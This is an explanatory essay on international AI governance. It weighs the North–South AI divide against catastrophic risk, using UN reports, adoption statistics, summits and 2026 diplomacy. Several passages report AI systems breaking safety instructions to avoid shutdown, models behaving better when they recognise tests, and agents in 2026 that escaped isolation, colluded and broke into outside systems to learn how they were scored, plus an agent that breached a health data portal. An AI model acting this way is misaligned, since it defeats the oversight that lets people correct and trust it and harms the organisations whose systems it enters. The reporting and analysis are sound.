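# Is the North–South "AI divide" the central problem for international AI governance?

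## What each side wants put first

International AI governance is the set of agreements, forums and expert panels through which states try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) together. It grew quickly from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Governments and researchers still disagree about whether it should deal first with the gap between richer and poorer countries or with the danger from the most capable systems.

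The AI divide is the difference between countries in access to AI and in the capacity to build, adapt, test and govern it. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, describes a company in the Global South (loosely, developing countries; the Global North is the richer, industrialised ones) that spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a single language model. The company rented its compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) from cloud providers, though owning the chips would have cost many times less.

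Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large, possibly irreversible harm from AI, through misuse or loss of human control. In a typical misuse scenario, a model gives an attacker the expertise they lack to engineer a pandemic. Loss of control could mean that a system copies itself from computer to computer and nobody can shut it down.

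### What the UN's advisers proposed

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the Advisory Body in October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. Their final report, published in September 2024, reflects a majority consensus, so individual members may not have agreed with every line.

The members described a "global governance deficit" made up of three gaps. The first is in representation. Most states have no part in the main initiatives outside the UN, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven that the members sampled. The members thought this affected which topics are discussed as well as who takes part, and that access to compute, training data and the use of AI in war get too little attention. The second gap is in coordination. Standards bodies, research programmes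 and training schemes have no common mechanism for working together, and even inside the UN system the members counted 29 documents specifically on AI, none of them binding. The third gap is between promises and results. Compliance is mostly voluntary, and many countries lack the skills, compute and data to act on what they have endorsed.

Seven recommendations followed.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body wanted it to do |
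|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and separately on new dangers as they emerge |
| Policy dialogue | Meet twice a year to compare approaches and, voluntarily, share serious AI incidents |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems |
| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, compute and data |
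| Global fund for AI | Help pay for such resources where countries cannot get them otherwise |
| Global AI data framework | Set common principles for the origin, use and exchange of training data |
| AI office | Support the other six from within the UN Secretariat and advise the Secretary-General |

The members declined to draw up a definitive list of risks. They preferred to ask who is vulnerable, and where, reasoning that the same system harms different people differently. They also drew on a UN office's May 2024 poll of 348 experts from 68 countries. In that poll, 78 per cent were concerned or very concerned about damage to the integrity of information, 75 per cent about states' use of AI in armed conflict, and 74 per cent about inequality from concentrated control of the technology. Fewer than half felt that way about unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, the item that included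 loss of human control. The question covered only the 18 months to November 2025, so it is poor evidence of what the experts feared in the longer run.

The Advisory Body was asked to consider a new international agency for AI, but decided against proposing one immediately. Its consultations had found little interest among states in an expensive new organisation, and its members thought nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. States would also have to agree on treaty obligations before any agency could enforce them. But the members named developments that could change their judgment: the prospect of AI systems that no one can control or contain, the prospect of systems that no one can trace to a person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". They conceded that, because AI develops so quickly, waiting for a threat to emerge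 might mean responding too late.

None of this ranks inclusion above safety. The co-chairs, Carme Artigas and James Manyika, wrote in Project Syndicate that guarding against harm was critical and that seizing AI's opportunities was "just as important". The Advisory Body suggested risk thresholds and safety frameworks as an initial priority for the policy dialogue, and these are close to the other camp's main concerns. Some readers in the Global South also thought the report did too little about inequality. Timcke (2024), who works at Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town, found in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* that the concentration of power and the widening gap between countries had become less prominent than in the first draft, and that redistribution was still a distant prospect.

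The report addresses both concerns, but its proposals lean toward practical help with the divide. Three of the seven would spread skills, money or data, and none would restrict or inspect a frontier model. The members said openly that they had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks. For the gravest dangers they proposed a "watching brief", which leaves catastrophic risk under observation until the evidence or the politics changes.

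### The case for the divide

The most direct argument for starting with the divide is that its harm can already be seen, not just forecast. Opening the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure had been nearly half a trillion dollars the previous year and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Eleven days later, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that a third of humanity is still offline (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). The harm includes missed benefits, such as the early cancer diagnosis that a rural clinic could make if it had software to read its scans.

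This shows that the harm exists, but not how much of it AI governance could remove. Many people are offline because they lack electricity, cables or income, and these shortages predate AI.

Another argument is that rules written by a handful of governments and companies lack legitimacy, because everyone else has to live with decisions in which they had no say. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that talks on AI governance are legitimate only if the Global South takes part in substance and has an equal voice. It regards AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for developing countries. Guterres had made a similar point in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* summary, he insisted that a few wealthy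 countries or billionaires could not determine AI's future alone.

Legitimacy also matters in practice, because states are less likely to enforce rules that others wrote for them. How much this matters for frontier AI depends on costs. The Advisory Body observed that any given AI system becomes cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems become more expensive. The rising cost of advanced systems keeps the number of frontier developers small, so an agreement among their host countries could cover most of them. But as older systems become cheaper, capabilities that were once at the frontier spread to many more places, and an agreement among a few countries is not enough to govern their use there.

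The argument from capacity is the strongest, because it holds even for someone who cares only about safety. Governments have to carry out the agreements they sign, and a ministry with no one able to test a model cannot tell whether the model breaks a rule. The South Centre counted the institutional ability to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems" among the gaps to close. Its seven requests include finance, mandatory technology transfer, national control over training data and support for open-source AI. They also include a real role for developing countries in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks, though its statement does not address catastrophic harm.

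Guterres fits this camp only loosely. In Geneva he listed safety, including common baselines for frontier systems, as the first of four priorities and capacity as the third. In Shanghai he put capacity first and safety second, and praised China's open-source strategy. The order seems to depend on the occasion, and he did not say in either speech that one goal should wait for the other.

### The case for catastrophic risk

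The opposing view reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence declaration that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They called this "a" global priority and did not ask governments to put it ahead of poverty or inequality.

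Governments took up the theme that November at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They included Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, so the concern extended beyond the Global North. The same governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. They also started a series of scientific assessments. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser.

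The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is the clearest statement of the present position. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the campaign as the UN General Assembly opened in September 2025. More than 200 prominent figures had signed at the launch, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025); the organisers later counted over 300, including former presidents of Colombia and Peru. The signatories want states to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited AI behaviours and uses, with robust enforcement. The campaign endorses no particular list, but the organisers' examples include handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, letting systems replicate without human authorisation, and building systems that no one can switch off immediately.

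Those who put catastrophic risk first begin with irreversibility. A country that invests too little in AI skills can change course and make up at least some of the loss, but there may be no chance to recover from an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control over AI. Even people who think such an event is unlikely therefore have a reason to act before the proof is complete. But the death of a patient who couldn't get a diagnosis is also irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not settle which problem should come first. The comparison has to rest on the scale and probability of each harm.

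The harm can also cross borders. A pathogen or a self-spreading program can reach countries that had no part in making it, but a country's regulations stop at its border, and a company that dislikes them can move elsewhere. This is the basis for the claim that no state can prevent the harm alone. At the launch, the French Center for AI Safety (2025) argued that fragmented national efforts cannot manage a borderless technology. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a country that restrains its own developers may see a rival's developers overtake them.

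The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* organisers want a treaty and an international body to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would license advanced systems and audit them for safety. This part of the plan is open to the capacity argument, since many states have no such regulator.

### What the UN has created

Two of the Advisory Body's seven proposals became UN institutions within a year. States agreed to them in principle in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and on 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted their detailed terms without a vote. Both deal only with civilian AI.

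Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They assess existing research and publish a summary report each year, plus thematic briefs if they see a need. The summary report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. In their preliminary report of mid-2026, they found no guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026).

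The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society once a year for up to two days. The Advisory Body had wanted two meetings a year. The Dialogue first met in Geneva and will meet in New York in 2027. The UN General Assembly asked it to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides, and listed safe and trustworthy AI first among its topics. Each meeting ends with a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The 2027 co-chairs will also consult states on "common understandings" for a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether to continue both institutions. Neither institution can make binding rules, inspect laboratories or penalise anyone.

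### Four meanings of "central problem"

People who call the divide, or catastrophic risk, the central problem of AI governance may be making any of four claims.

People who call a problem central may mean that it does the most harm. Whether it does is a question of evidence, and it is hard to answer because it requires comparing losses that people can measure today with larger ones that may never happen. On these grounds, some argue that exclusion is already doing observable harm, and others that a catastrophe would be irreversible.

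People who call the divide central may mean that it must be solved before other problems can be. The arguments from legitimacy and capacity are arguments for this claim. They could succeed even if the divide does less harm than a catastrophe would, provided that no safety agreement can work without broad participation and competent regulators.

A different claim is that most states rank the AI divide first. This can be checked against their votes, speeches and negotiating positions. A majority of states may not represent a majority of people, and may not include the few governments whose countries have frontier AI developers.

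People who call the divide the central problem may instead mean that it is the problem international bodies can do most about. The fact that no state can stop a borderless danger alone does not give the UN the power to stop it. A forum that can only talk and publish may achieve more by training regulators than by trying to restrain the leading laboratories.

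## How large the divide is, and how strong the evidence of catastrophic risk is

Researchers have measured the AI divide by how many people use AI, where companies train and run it, and which governments help set rules for it. Which countries count as haves and have-nots depends on the measure. The evidence on catastrophic risk consists of laboratory tests, a few real incidents and expert judgement.

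### Who uses AI

Microsoft publishes the most regular figures on use. Its researchers estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. They start with anonymised usage data from Microsoft's platforms and adjust it for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives estimates for early 2026 of 27.5 per cent in the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft released the next edition, which covers 147 economies, on 21 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). By then the figures had reached 28.8 and 16.2 per cent, the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported.

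| Period | North | South | Gap (percentage points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The first two rows cover half-years and the last two cover quarters, so comparisons between them are a little rough.

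Microsoft (2026) titled its account of the 2025 figures "A Widening Digital Divide", and the gap in percentage points has grown in every edition, but the ratio has hardly changed. Between late 2025 and early 2026 the gap grew by about a seventh, from 10.6 to 12.1 points, while the ratio rose from about 1.75 to 1.79. In the second quarter the ratio fell to 1.78, which could be due to rounding. The two measures differ because when two unequal rates of use grow by the same proportion, the gap in points grows but the ratio stays the same. If use doubles from 20 to 40 per cent in one place and from 10 to 20 per cent in another, the gap doubles from 10 to 20 points, but the first place still has twice the rate of the second.

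Whether the divide is widening depends on how it is measured. The gap in percentage points, meaning how many more people in every hundred use AI in the North than in the South, is growing. The ratio of the two usage rates is a better guide to the South's relative progress, and by that measure the South is not catching up, but it is not falling much further behind either.

The averages also don't show how many users the South already has. Microsoft's worldwide figure of 18.8 per cent for the second quarter is possible only if about four-fifths of working-age people live in the countries Microsoft counts as the South, so roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users live there too. Nor do the country rankings neatly follow the North–South line. In the first quarter the United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1 per cent and Singapore second at 63.4, though both belong to the G77, the main bloc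 of developing countries at the UN. The United States ranked 21st, at 31.3 per cent.

Microsoft concedes that its measure is imperfect. It counts a person who tried a chatbot once the same as one who uses it all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The South must include China to hold four-fifths of the world's working-age people, so an error in China's figure would shift the South's average. Microsoft also sells AI and gains when governments treat adoption as a goal, although this interest does not obviously bias the estimated gap in either direction.

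Much of the gap in AI use comes from older gaps, such as the one in internet access. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1 per cent of people in the North use the internet, compared with 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet use gives a rough rate of AI use among people online, which in early 2026 was about 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South. This lowers the North–South ratio from 1.79 to 1.3. The estimate is crude, because the internet figures cover all ages and Microsoft already uses internet access in its adjustments, but it suggests that a policy aimed only at AI would leave much of the gap in AI use in place.

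Language explains some of the rest. Twelve of the 15 economies where use grew fastest between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia, and Microsoft thinks a main reason is that models have become better at Asian languages. The share of people using AI rose by 43 per cent in South Korea and 36 per cent in Thailand. Speakers of smaller languages have gained much less. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (preliminary report, July 2026) gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides, an error that could kill a patient. Counts of users don't measure such differences in quality.

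Adoption figures are a fair measure of who has AI but a poor measure of who benefits from it, because even a tool that works well may do its users little good. The Scientific Panel describes a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice than those without AI, but they underperformed in a later assessment. A tutoring version that gave hints and worked through problems in steps reduced this harm. In India, by contrast, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this prevented blindness because a network of clinics was already in place to treat those who had the disease.

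### Who builds AI

The divide in production is far wider. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to the Scientific Panel. China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the models.

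The compute shares leave out clusters that their owners have kept secret. The model count comes from Stanford University's AI Index and depends on which models its compilers regard as notable. It also weights all models equally, however advanced they are, so it is a better guide to where AI research happens than to who leads it.

This line separates two countries from all the others, which include Germany and Japan as well as India and Kenya. Those other countries together account for the remaining 10 per cent of the compute and the remaining 13 notable models. If China belongs to the South, as Microsoft's totals imply, the South produced about a third of the notable models.

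Rich countries other than the United States and China are still much better placed than poor ones. They can afford to rent compute, and some of them control supplies that American and Chinese developers need. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips. Each has at least 80 per cent of its world market. Few developing countries have comparable leverage.

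An earlier map, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), sorted countries by the chips in the public cloud data centres on their territory. "Compute North" countries hosted chips suitable for training advanced models, "Compute South" countries hosted chips better suited to running models that others had trained, and "Compute Desert" countries hosted none. The map showed which governments had AI hardware within their legal reach. But a country could belong to the Compute North even if a foreign company owned every chip in it, and in 2025 the same researchers examined control by territory, cloud provider and chip maker separately.

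The United States' lead in compute is unlikely to shrink soon. The Scientific Panel reproduces a projection that the largest American cloud and technology companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from about $150 billion in 2023. This is around three times what the rest of the world spends.

A country needs technical expertise as well as compute to govern AI. The Scientific Panel found that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that most governments in advanced economies have too few technical staff to keep up. The argument that safety agreements need competent regulators therefore also applies to much of the North. A programme that trained officials only in developing countries would leave part of this shortage unaddressed.

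### Who takes part in governing it

The best-known number about participation comes from the Advisory Body, which found that 118 countries took part in none of the seven initiatives it sampled. The Scientific Panel gives the same number and credits it to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

The seven were the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A country counted as a participant if it had endorsed the text or joined the drafting group. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. The 118 countries that took part in none make up about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members.

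This count records who was present, which is weak evidence of influence. A government that signed one summit declaration counts as a participant even if it did not help write it, so the number may understate how many countries lack real influence. On the other hand, several of the seven initiatives come from groups with restricted membership. No developing country belongs to the G7, for example, so the absence of developing countries from a G7 statement is to be expected.

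The count of 118 countries also predates both the Scientific Panel, whose members include experts from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Senegal, and the Global Dialogue, which any state can attend. By late 2026 it is no longer evidence that those countries have nowhere to discuss AI. They may still struggle to make use of a seat, since less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the Scientific Panel.

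### What tests can show about catastrophic risk

No comparable statistics exist for catastrophic risk, because the catastrophes in question have not happened. Researchers instead study whether AI systems have dangerous abilities, whether they follow instructions, and whether people could stop them if they did not.

The evidence on AI models' abilities is strongest for cybersecurity. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, fixed some 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025. In April 2026, with the help of advanced models, it fixed 423. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and the Scientific Panel notes that developers have restricted access to such models for this reason.

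The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to make a dangerous pathogen. But the Scientific Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how large this risk is, or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.

The Scientific Panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Its main concern is AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little or no supervision. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

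The missing guarantee would be weak evidence alone, since engineers cannot give one for most complex technologies. The observed violations are stronger evidence, but it is hard to know how far they generalise. Researchers often design these tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results may overstate how often it would occur in ordinary use. They may also understate it, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and the Scientific Panel reports that leading models are getting better at recognising tests.

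These findings are hard to dismiss as a preoccupation of rich countries, because the Scientific Panel's members come from every region and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The report represents a broad consensus, though no member has to agree with every point. It concludes cautiously that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without saying how likely they are.

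### The incidents of 2026

Agents also broke rules outside the laboratory in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the evaluation calculated their scores.

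A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

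These cases are in one respect better evidence than a laboratory test, because the agents entered real systems that belonged to other organisations, and their behaviour can't be blamed on an artificial set-up. This makes it much harder to argue that loss of control is purely speculative. The cases also bear on the divide, since even Australia, a rich country with capable regulators, took about three months to hear that an American company's agent had got into its health data.

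Both incidents were still far from catastrophic, since neither caused large-scale harm or involved anything close to a system that nobody can shut down. The 19 cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because outsiders don't know how many tasks OpenAI's agents completed without trouble or how many violations went unnoticed.

### Comparing a measured gap with an unmeasured risk

The divide is easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe because researchers can observe today's gaps in use, compute and participation. But how much those gaps will hurt poorer countries in ten years depends on how valuable AI becomes, and forecasts vary widely. The Scientific Panel cites conservative estimates that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over a decade, and others that it will raise economic output by 5 to 7 per cent. In one scenario of nearly full automation, output rises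 about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Most of the research behind such forecasts comes from the United States and Europe, so it is doubtful how well it applies to Kenya or Bangladesh.

For catastrophic risk, even the present level is unknown. Experts infer it from what systems can do and how they have behaved so far. This uncertainty can change which problem looks worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the divide does one unit of harm every year and a catastrophe would do a thousand. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, its expected harm is ten units a year, ten times that of the divide. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, its expected harm is a tenth of that of the divide. We can't determine from the tests or the incidents which of these probabilities is closer to the truth.

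Both uncertainties also depend on how powerful AI becomes. If it becomes as powerful as the boldest forecasters expect, countries that are left out will lose much more, and a system that escapes control will be much more dangerous. If progress stalls, both problems shrink. Someone who dismisses catastrophic risk because they think AI is overrated should therefore expect the divide to do less harm too.

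### The evidence dilemma

Governments normally wait for better evidence before making expensive decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to prevent the harm. If they act sooner, they may regulate the wrong thing or hold back useful technology for nothing. The Scientific Panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", and Bengio's safety report also describes the problem.

The speed of AI development makes this worse than it is for most technologies. One study cited by the Scientific Panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, by the time researchers publish a year-long evaluation of a system, its successors can handle tasks three to eight times as long. The Panel treats some results in its own report as a minimum because models have since improved.

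The dilemma counts against the Advisory Body's approach of only monitoring the gravest dangers, as its members partly conceded. It does not by itself justify any particular restriction, because a government that acts without evidence can choose the wrong restriction.

Waiting for evidence is also a risk in decisions about the divide. Factories had electricity for decades before clear gains in productivity appeared, so a country that waits for proof that AI raises productivity may start building skills and infrastructure very late. But as those who put catastrophic risk first argue, a late start is easier to correct than a catastrophe.

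The Scientific Panel regards the dilemma as serious but not insurmountable. The remedies it discusses include monitoring systems after their release, reporting incidents and giving trusted outside evaluators deeper access to models. For now, developers design most of the safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The people and equipment for independent testing are mostly in the places where companies build AI. A country with no evaluators of its own can do little to get the evidence sooner and must rely on what companies and a few better-equipped governments decide to publish.

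## What governments and the public ask for

Many developing countries ask for access to AI and a say in the rules, and some also want controls on frontier AI. Rich countries disagree about whether to have international controls at all. The dispute is often summarised as the South wanting inclusion and the North wanting safety, which describes the South better than the North.

### The summits

The international AI summits began with safety and moved towards access.

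| Summit | Name | What its declaration put first |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | AI's opportunities in the opening lines, then joint work on frontier risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusion as linked goals |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Wider access to the resources for building and using AI |

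The order of topics in multilateral documents on AI is weak evidence of what governments care about. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) shows that these documents habitually pair opportunities with risks. Even the Bletchley declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, describes "enormous global opportunities". Practical commitments are better evidence. In Seoul, companies made voluntary promises to assess the risks of their models and to set thresholds for unacceptable dangers, as recounted in *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), from the Turkish-language news site Perspektif.

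The change of emphasis came in Paris, at a summit that France hosted and India co-chaired, so it did not follow the North–South line. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. British officials wanted more on global governance and national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. A summit's host chooses the theme and leads the drafting, so the declaration mostly shows what the host wanted and what other governments would accept.

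### What states agreed on in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 drew a much wider group than Bletchley's 28 countries. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs saw four areas in which views were converging, which the UN's office for digital technologies lists in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

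- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, compute, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and developers must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
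- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate because every state belongs to it.

Frontier safety is not among the four, and the nearest thing to it is the general remark about weighing risks. The list is good evidence that almost all states can agree about the divide when they meet. It is weaker evidence that they rank the divide first, because a list of agreements leaves out anything states care about but dispute. Guterres put safety first when he opened the meeting.

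### The speeches of September 2026

Leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five statements four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Days before the debate, Guterres had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, a list that includes both sides' main concerns.

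*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects passages from 11 governments, some of which asked for material help. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, wanted technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, backed a fund for capacity-building and said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". She also linked AI infrastructure to cobalt and other minerals, as did South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, who wanted more of Africa's minerals processed on the continent. Minerals could give countries with few chips of their own some bargaining power.

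Others wanted influence or independence. Mia Mottley of Barbados called for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, rejected a risk-first approach most sharply, saying "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", but he also acknowledged that AI could serve "to wage war".

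These governments want different things. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI, while Argentina's Javier Milei promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively. Strict global rules would limit the independence that India wants. Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that slowing down must not become gatekeeping. Calls for inclusion also come from outside the South. South Korea, a rich country with its own AI industry, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

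The passages are short, and two journalists chose them, so they are not a representative sample. They do show that the South has no single position on regulation.

### Who signed the call for control

The best test of whether developing countries will support frontier safety came on 21 September, when Finland and Norway responded to that summer's agent incidents by launching a joint, non-binding appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

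Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at the launch. Kenya and South Africa are the clearest examples of developing countries among them. Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed and belong to the G77, but they are rich. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye signed too, and are outside the G77 but poorer than most of the European signatories. India, Nigeria, Brazil, Indonesia and Bangladesh were not on the launch list.

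Countries in both the North and the South supported the call, but support was lower in the South. Five of the G77's more than 130 members signed at the launch, compared with 15 of the 60 or so other UN members. The difference may partly reflect whom the Finns and Norwegians approached first.

The signatories also adopted part of the other side's agenda. They wrote that tighter controls must not leave poorer countries further behind in benefiting from AI, and asked for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. This makes it easier for governments such as South Africa's to sign. Three days after the launch, Lamola told the General Assembly that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules.

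Perspektif reported that by 25 September the number of countries had grown to 26, including France. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland were still not among them. In Paris in November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

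### The Security Council and the two AI powers

On 23 September the Security Council met to discuss the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation says it was the Council's first meeting specifically on this subject. France, which held the presidency, argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain.

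Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members. Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

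The governments disagreed more than the briefers did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for China's state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, he also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. President Trump had dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". France wanted common rules within the UN, and Britain's foreign secretary argued that people would get AI's full benefits only with regulation in place.

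China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for international cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described this as a call for shared global governance, in contrast to the American position. China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization. But Fu's formula leaves open what China would accept if the two goals conflicted, and China did not sign the Finnish–Norwegian call. Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls.

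The United States objects mainly to worldwide institutions, not to every agreement. The Center on International Cooperation also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. But the United States has most of the world's AI compute and is the country most able to restrain frontier developers, so its opposition to global control is the clearest evidence against the idea that the North's first priority is safety.

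Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, also called for inclusion at this meeting. She said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She objected to how states make the rules, and her objection is compatible with strict rules.

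### What African strategies put first

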